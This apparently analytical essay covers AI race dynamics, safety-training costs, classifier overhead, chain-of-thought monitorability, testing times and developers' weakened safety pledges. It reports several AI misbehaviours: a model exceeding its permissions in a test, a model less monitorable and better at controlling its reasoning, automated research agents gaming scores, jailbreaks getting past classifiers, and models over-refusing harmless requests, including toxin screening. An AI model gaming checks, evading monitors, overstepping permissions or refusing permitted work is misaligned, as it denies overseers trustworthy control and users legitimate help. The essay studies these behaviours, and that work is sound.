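Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that developers choose Unsafe less often when a few of them compete with many others and most compete with only a few. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on that well-connected minority. This probably doesn't help much with frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

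### The game with real players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants first picked one of six gambles, which measured their taste for risk. They then took a comprehension test, after which the software paired them and each played a company racing for "technological supremacy".

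The round payoffs were those in the top row of the table, so nobody could be found out. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Players who tied for first faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none and kept their round payoffs.

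Two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect slightly more at the 10% maximum, 61.2 units each, but only 27.2 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting data. They had expected safer play at 90% than at 60%, and people's taste for risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%, a difference well within chance. Their choice of gamble didn't predict their choices in the race either.

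Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in this version, somewhat more than in either of the others (*p* = 0.049 for each comparison). This is weak evidence that danger deters people, because the versions ran at different times with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between versions are not significant.

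### What players responded to

After finding so little effect of risk, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how participants' choices depended on what had already happened in the race. They had not planned these exploratory analyses in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the results. The analyses covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

In the table below, a positive coefficient means more Unsafe play, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The full models let each effect depend on what both players did in the previous round and on their positions. In these models, the coefficients for the rival's move apply when the player last chose Safe, and those for the lead apply when both players last chose Safe.

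| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Simple model | Simple model, with first choice | Full model | Full model, with first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.863* | 0.832* | 0.640* | 0.607* |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.106 | 0.065 | −0.238 | −0.296* |
| Player chose Unsafe in round one | – | 0.207 | – | 0.217 |

The rival's last move is the best predictor of a player's choice. If the rival chose Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing it are about 1.8 times higher (a coefficient of 0.607), so a player who would otherwise choose it half the time would do so about 65% of the time. But the coefficient shrinks to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057) in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to choose Unsafe. Some of the effect may therefore come from pairs settling into a shared habit rather than from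 players responding to each other's latest move.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. In the full model with the first choice included, each step behind raises the odds of Unsafe play by about a third, but only when both players have just chosen Safe (*p* = 0.048). Without the first choice, the effect is not significant (*p* = 0.113). In the simple models, the coefficient has the opposite sign. In the full models, a player who has just chosen Unsafe is also slightly more likely to choose it again when ahead, not behind.

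Part of the trouble is that luck doesn't affect the players' progress. A player can fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival, so position is hard to separate from temperament. An experimenter could separate them by randomly assigning unequal starting positions. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) varies the starting positions in a laboratory patent race.

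Even if being behind had a solid effect, fear might not be the cause. Losers face no setback, so a player who is well behind can take the higher Unsafe payoff without risk, as long as they don't catch up.

Players who chose Unsafe in round one also tended to choose it later. This association is significant in a model without the previous round's moves, but only marginally significant once the model includes them. Together, these factors explain little of the variation in players' choices.

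### Four simple strategies

To make sense of these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which each player follows one of four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

Simulated players compare their earnings with others' and tend to copy whoever earns more, but occasionally switch at random. When they reliably copy higher earners, Always Unsafe dominates at the 10% maximum, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%.

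Always Safe does badly in all three versions. A rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats it by half a step and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

Conditionally Safe does well at the 90% maximum because losing can earn more than keeping up. Against a rival who is always Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, but earns 16.6 units over nine rounds with no risk. A player who matched the rival throughout would expect to earn 6.8. At the 60% maximum, the expected earnings from matching the rival rise to 27.2, so losing on purpose is no longer the better choice.

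Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that this version of the model predicts 98.0% Unsafe play at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. Real players chose Unsafe just over half the time in both cases. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by assuming that players copy success only weakly. In the fitted model, a player who compares earnings with someone earning 40 units more switches to that person's strategy about 60% of the time. A player who ignored earnings would switch 50% of the time.

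The researchers chose both the strategies and this setting after seeing the data. The fit therefore shows that simple reciprocal behaviour could have produced the results, but is not independent evidence that it did.

### Other contests and races

Earlier experiments give some support to the idea that competition can make people reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize them as showing that people often take more risk when it improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect varies with the rules, gender and whether people have won or lost before. Few of these experiments involve a repeated race in which cutting corners makes a player faster but adds to the danger, although Zizzo studied a repeated patent race under uncertainty in 2002.

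In an arms race experiment by Abbink (2019), two players could buy weapons, and the one with more could pay to destroy nearly all of the other's future earnings. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's stockpiles, which fits the result from the economic models that more information about a rival doesn't always make a race safer. Trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely, but did not necessarily prevent a costly build-up.

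Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI models play the same race game in 2026. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven AI models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did. In races with three to five AI players, adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe.

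These results are weak evidence of how people or companies behave. In a separate test of whether an AI model could follow the game, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story.

### From players to companies

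Every player in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't measure the competitive tradeoff. Their conclusion that policy should reduce competitive pressure may be right, but they did not vary that pressure.

A careless player could also lose only their own earnings, whereas a catastrophe in the economic models hits every developer. Han and colleagues calculate that sharing the risk changes little in short races and makes developers more willing to take risks in long ones, so the experiment may understate the problem. It also leaves out harm to customers and bystanders.

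It is harder to say whether the small stakes made participants more or less careful than a company would be. They spent about 20 minutes on the session and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company deciding whether to release a model has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, which could make it more careful, but its managers also have far more to gain from winning.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, comes closer to how organisations behave. Participants play governments and technology companies that can negotiate, spy on one another and sign agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies in the games generally ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation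 usually came only when governments stepped in. The findings are based on the recollections of three facilitators, with no comparison group. The game is also partly meant to teach people about catastrophic AI risk, so participants may have raced partly because it led them to expect a race.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built the benefit of skipping safety into the rules of their game. Players knew that it would make them exactly 50% faster in that round, and they never had to stop midway to repair the damage. Huang's argument depends on the possibility that a company loses more time later by skipping safety work, which the game rules out.

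## What safety measures cost in performance, computing and time

In the race game, the researchers set careful players' speed at two-thirds that of careless ones. Real safety measures vary far more in how much computing they use and how much they reduce performance. One of Anthropic's filters adds about 1% to the computing a model needs, while a small model's score on reasoning tests fell by two-thirds when researchers trained it to refuse harmful requests. These tradeoffs determine how much a developer in a race would gain by skimping on safety.

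### Training a model to behave safely

In safety training, a developer further trains a capable model on examples of desired behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. This changes the parameters, the internal numbers the model uses for every task, so the model can get worse at maths or coding. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax or safety tax.

The idea of a safety tax goes back to early work on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and others with first studying the tax in 2021. Lin and colleagues later found that human-feedback training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness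 in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Of the remedies they tried, blending the parameters from before and after the training worked best, and it reduced the loss but did not fully remove it.

Safety training again reduced performance, this time more severely, in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning training had made it much better at maths and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. They then trained it on 1,000 safety examples, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia chips.

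| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The computing cost almost nothing, but the model trained on brief refusals was worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason. The brief refusals all contained the same short train of thought, so the model may have learned to think less about every question, including the maths. Training on reasoned refusals harmed its reasoning less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

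This is probably close to a worst case. Huang and colleagues trained the model only on refusals, with no maths or coding mixed in, and they call their procedure simplified. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its R1 model for harmlessness and reasoning at the same time in a final stage.

Later results suggest that much of the loss in performance came from poor training data. Xie and colleagues suspected that safety examples reduce performance when another model has written them in an unfamiliar style. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary safety training cut reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the examples. When the model first rephrased the same examples in its own words, its accuracy was between 42.3% and 48.7%, and it was about as safe. They also found that as few as 10 examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful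 requests effectively, so it could apparently already recognize such requests and needed little training to refuse them.

By November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, had nearly eliminated the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. They train a model on safety and reasoning problems together, and remove the part of any safety adjustment that would make reasoning worse. On tests of maths, coding and knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 65.5% to 64.8%, and a 14-billion-parameter model from 73.4% to 73.8%. The smaller model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. They also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

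However, the 7-billion-parameter model also refused more harmless requests, a loss to users that maths scores don't measure. It refused 22.3% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.7%. Without extra training to reduce such refusals, it refused 47.7%. These requests come from tests designed to catch overcautious models, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, the company also built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in this test Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

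This supports Zuckerberg's view that customers are buying alignment, but it is weaker evidence about how much safety work reduces a model's capability. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and Astra is more capable in general. Comparing two generations can't show how much more capable Astra would have been if OpenAI had spent less on safety.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

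*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype filter that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it impossible to sell. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to less than 5%. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and this version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same methods to cover biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

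A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper design. As Claude writes an answer, it produces internal signals that it would normally discard. A very small program called a probe reads these signals in every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. The researchers compared this with three earlier designs:

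| Design | Computing, relative to the old design | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers (old design) | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

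Anthropic first used 50% more computing to get better protection, then found ways to get it with a small fraction of the original amount. The comparison of protection is rough, because testers found few serious weaknesses in the four systems (13, 2, 5 and 1) and the systems guarded different versions of Claude. However, the fall in computing is so large that the uncertainty about protection doesn't change the overall finding.

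Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing for one of the company's large models and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it calls an 87% drop from the first generation. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in which the system judged real traffic in the background. The like-for-like drop is about a third, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic.

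Reducing the computing and time that safety checks take usually has drawbacks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running AI models, describes such drawbacks in how the leading developers screen traffic. For example, OpenAI's Safety Reasoner uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what it examines, so it never examines anything they miss. OpenAI also sometimes runs it separately from the main model so that users don't have to wait, so its verdict can come after the answer.

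A few people can also bear a heavy burden even when the average is low. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether AI models could screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% and 76.4%. The purpose of the exercise was to spot toxins, so these refusals got in the way of a safety tool. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not decline any sequences.

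### What this means for a million requests

Suppose a service handles a million requests and spends one cent of computing on each, or $10,000 in total. The one-cent cost is hypothetical, but the percentages are Anthropic's published figures for its two generations of classifiers.

| | First generation | Latest generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | 1% |
| Extra cost | $2,370 | $100 |
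| Requests the service can handle if it can't get more computing | 808,000 | 990,000 |
| Requests refused because of the classifiers | 3,800 | 500 |

The third row matters most to a company that is short of chips. The first generation would force it to turn away almost a fifth of its customers or slow service for everyone, while the latest would use about 1% of its capacity.

The 500 refusals could cost the developer more than the $100 if even a few chemists get tired of them and switch to a rival. If 10,000 of the requests concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals are among them, the system refuses 1 in 20 of those requests. Cunningham and colleagues count every refusal, so the system may have been right to refuse some of the 500.

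### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Reasoning models write down their steps in a chain of thought, and a developer can have a second AI system check it for signs that the model is about to break a rule. This works only if the chain of thought is intelligible and reveals enough about what the model is doing. The developer has to pay for the second system and may also have to give up training methods or designs that would make the model more efficient but its reasoning harder to follow.

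OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools, such as browsing or running code, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost" without giving a figure. This monitoring could easily take more computing than screening chats for questions about weapons, since agents write a great deal as they work.

The second loss, in performance, is much harder to measure because the developer decided not to build the model needed for comparison. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) suggests that the loss need not be large. In experiments on small open models, readable reasoning emerged as a by-product of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It was only weakly related to ability, positively for some models and subjects and negatively for others. One model with 1.5 billion parameters became highly monitorable after training only on following instructions, but its performance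 fell substantially. So readable reasoning does not reduce performance by a fixed amount, at least in models of this size.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its Astra model was less monitorable than Sol. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease". *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the standard tests measure how much a model's chain of thought reveals about its misbehaviour. Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's, and Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there.

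OpenAI points out that its evidence of Astra evading detection comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall. These findings are reassuring about Astra's present behaviour, but they also make OpenAI more dependent on behavioural tests just as one way of checking those tests gets weaker.

Astra also reportedly uses a more efficient design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the model several times. Fortune (2026) reported that the design alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy it and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Their concern was not necessarily that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist,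 Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If the more efficient designs are harder to read, a developer that avoids them alone will lose efficiency relative to its rivals, which is an argument for a rule that covers all developers.

### Testing before release

Testing uses staff, computing and calendar time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that outside testers spent about 4,720 hours on the prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. That is less than three years' work for one person, shared among 183 active participants. Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total, about $20 an hour. Cunningham and colleagues report another 1,736 hours for the latest system.

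These sums are trivial for a frontier developer, but they cover only one safeguard against one category of misuse, and they leave out the cost of Anthropic's own staff. A full set of tests before release would also cover cyberattacks, deception and the model's behaviour as an agent.

Calendar time is probably the hardest thing for a company in a race to give up. Hiring more testers shortens only some of the work. The one serious weakness in Anthropic's latest classifier took 30 hours to find, so a company that gave each tester a single day might well have missed it. Developers also have to repeat tests when they change something. Cunningham and colleagues ran between 198,000 and 695,000 test queries on each of their four designs. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and adding staff can't shorten that wait.

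Testing will tend to take longer as developers give their agents longer tasks, whereas the overhead of classifiers has fallen. OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before employees can use them internally, so a slow test can now delay research as well as sales.

### Using AI to speed up safety research

If AI systems can do safety research, progress in AI may reduce the resources that safety requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI systems can do this research on ten known problems, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. Two of the researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

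Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. After seeing the score, the agent tried again, and could also learn from the other agents' results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in knowledge, maths or following instructions.

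The agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, the researchers had collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers each earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost $128, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. These figures exclude the chips used for training. The contest also favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per problem, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The best of 150 noisy scores will also overstate how well that method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat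 the result as a direct comparison.

Researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

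Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but an agent that put more effort into cheating could have been harder to catch.

The researchers also acknowledge that they did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training can undo safety. They add that their methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure, and that the agents need a test to improve against, so they cannot fix a failure nobody has noticed yet.

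Their concern about pace is especially relevant to the debate between Huang and Amodei. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each experiment takes 30 minutes, but far fewer when the problem appears only over days of work. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so AI could speed up both capability and safety research and still leave safety further behind.

### Problems that money can't yet solve

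Engineers were able to reduce the overhead of classifiers because they could tell whether each design worked. Anthropic could try designs with less overhead and keep the ones that still stopped harmful requests and let harmless ones through. Researchers can also tell whether a solution works for the ten problems that Chen and colleagues chose.

Nobody has a reliable way to supervise an AI system on work that people can't judge, or to find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that using AI systems to research such problems could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. This could happen even if the AI systems doing the research were honest, and paying for more of their work would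 not necessarily help, because they might all make the same mistake.

Monitoring could end up in this category. OpenAI responded to Astra's lower monitorability by stressing the need for ways to audit a model that don't rely on reading its chain of thought. The company can fund that research, but it can't guarantee that a method will be ready for the next launch.

Huang is largely right that safety is an engineering problem when engineers understand the problem, and a company has little excuse for skipping a safeguard with a 1% overhead. But if a baseline requirement depends on a method that nobody has invented, the developer has to hold the model back for an unknown length of time to meet it. That delay can't be expressed as a percentage of a computing budget, and a developer with a close rival will find it much harder to accept than an extra month of testing.

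## How developers test, what they publish and what they promise

Some developers may be unwilling to spend even an extra month on testing. In 2024 and 2025, people who tested OpenAI's models told newspapers that they had a week or less to look for dangers before a launch. Several developers have released models without publishing their safety findings, and the leading developers have weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. Competition could explain all of this, but the companies have cited it mainly as a reason for weakening their promises.

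### Testing time at OpenAI

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The following spring its leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began. Three people told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressed to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The team compressed its testing into a single week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). "We basically failed at the process," one source said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

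OpenAI admitted that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. In a submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI also wrote that more than 100 outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had access to versions of the model for several months before release.

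Both accounts can be true. The outsiders worked on versions at different stages of training, while the safety team had a week for one set of tests. Months of work on early versions can uncover many problems but can't rule out a dangerous ability that appears late in training.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported that eight people familiar with the matter had also described fewer resources and less thorough tests to the newspaper. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, and that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

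| Model | Who tested | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Safety evaluators | Six months |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Outside red teamers, on successive versions | Several months |
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI's safety team, on catastrophic risks | One week |
| Models of early 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes less than a week |

The rows describe different kinds of testing by different people, so they don't form a trend. No frontier developer publishes a consistent series of testing times, so outsiders depend on leaks. People who are unhappy with a company's testing are more likely to contact a journalist than people who think it is fine. Most of the leaks concern OpenAI, which may be because it tests less than its rivals or just because more of its staff talk to journalists.

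Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave an innocent explanation for faster testing. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence". It said experts would still do slower, deeper checks.

Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases an update every month after one week of testing. Testing per release has fallen by 96%, but testing per year has fallen by only about half, from 26 weeks to 12. If automated tests now do in an hour what used to take staff a week, the company may even be testing more. It could still be taking more risk if one of the monthly updates is a big step up in capability.

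Automation helps least with the most worrying questions. Anthropic (2026) wrote, when explaining changes to its policy, that its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A developer could allow generous testing time before every release and still have this problem, because capabilities grow so quickly.

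Testing less often can also improve the tests, which a count of tests would not show. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and over improving their methods.

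Outside evaluators could provide a more independent record. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software. But evaluators disclose their access in different ways and do different jobs. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, Anthropic gives outside reviewers its risk report within a week of the board receiving it and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. These reviewers assess an argument about safety, which is much quicker than testing a model from scratch.

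The reports about GPT-4o show that OpenAI's leaders chose a launch date before they had the test results. This is a poor way to enforce a baseline requirement, because a team that finds a problem then has to persuade its bosses to cancel their plans. But companies without close rivals also set launch dates and are reluctant to miss them. The reports don't establish how much longer OpenAI would have tested if Google and Anthropic had been a year behind.

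### Missing and late safety documents

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested the model and its known risks. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". The day before, it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish the model's safety document until weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published one in August.

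Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, made an unusually public complaint about a competitor when he wrote on X that xAI had handled safety irresponsibly with Grok 4. He argued that without a system card, outsiders could not tell what safety training the model had received. He was right about this, although OpenAI stood to gain from the criticism and its own record that spring was imperfect.

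In the same month, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, published an account of his year there. He wrote that more people worked on safety than outsiders might think, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that OpenAI didn't publish most of their work. If he is right, the lack of a published document is weak evidence that a developer hasn't done the work. xAI could in principle have said in its defence that it too had done safety work it hadn't published.

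This defence is weak because outsiders can't check unpublished work and other developers can't learn from it. A system card published weeks after launch can still help researchers, but it comes too late for anyone to use it to argue for a delay.

French-Owen also described how his team built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks, from the first lines of code to the launch. Codex used a version of a model that OpenAI already had, so the seven weeks don't show how fast the company can train and test a new frontier model. But they do suggest how much people at such a company feel they lose by waiting. A team working at that pace could build almost four products in the six months that evaluators reportedly had for GPT-4.

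Developers sometimes publish findings that make their products look worse, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. Some publication is also now mandatory, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. It has two thresholds:

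- High: a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
- Critical: a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm. OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends what to do, but the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee.

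In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective.

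Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This somewhat overstates the change. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough. And the announcement mentions a rival's "high-risk system" without saying that OpenAI would release a Critical one. But OpenAI did write down, for the first time, that a competitor's behaviour could lower its own standard.

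The argument for the clause is sensible. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm and still annoy legitimate users. But once one developer has been careless, every other developer can make the same argument. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge whether this meaningfully increased the overall risk, and it would be losing customers to the rival at the time.

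The requirement to announce any adjustment is probably the best protection, because an announcement would do some damage to OpenAI's reputation. In September 2026 Altman said there should be "no qualifier" on a company's promise to be responsible, although OpenAI had published one in April 2025.

By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The immediate reasons for the rewrite were the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

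### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was stronger, so its retreat attracted more attention. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic summarised the 2024 version as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

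Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

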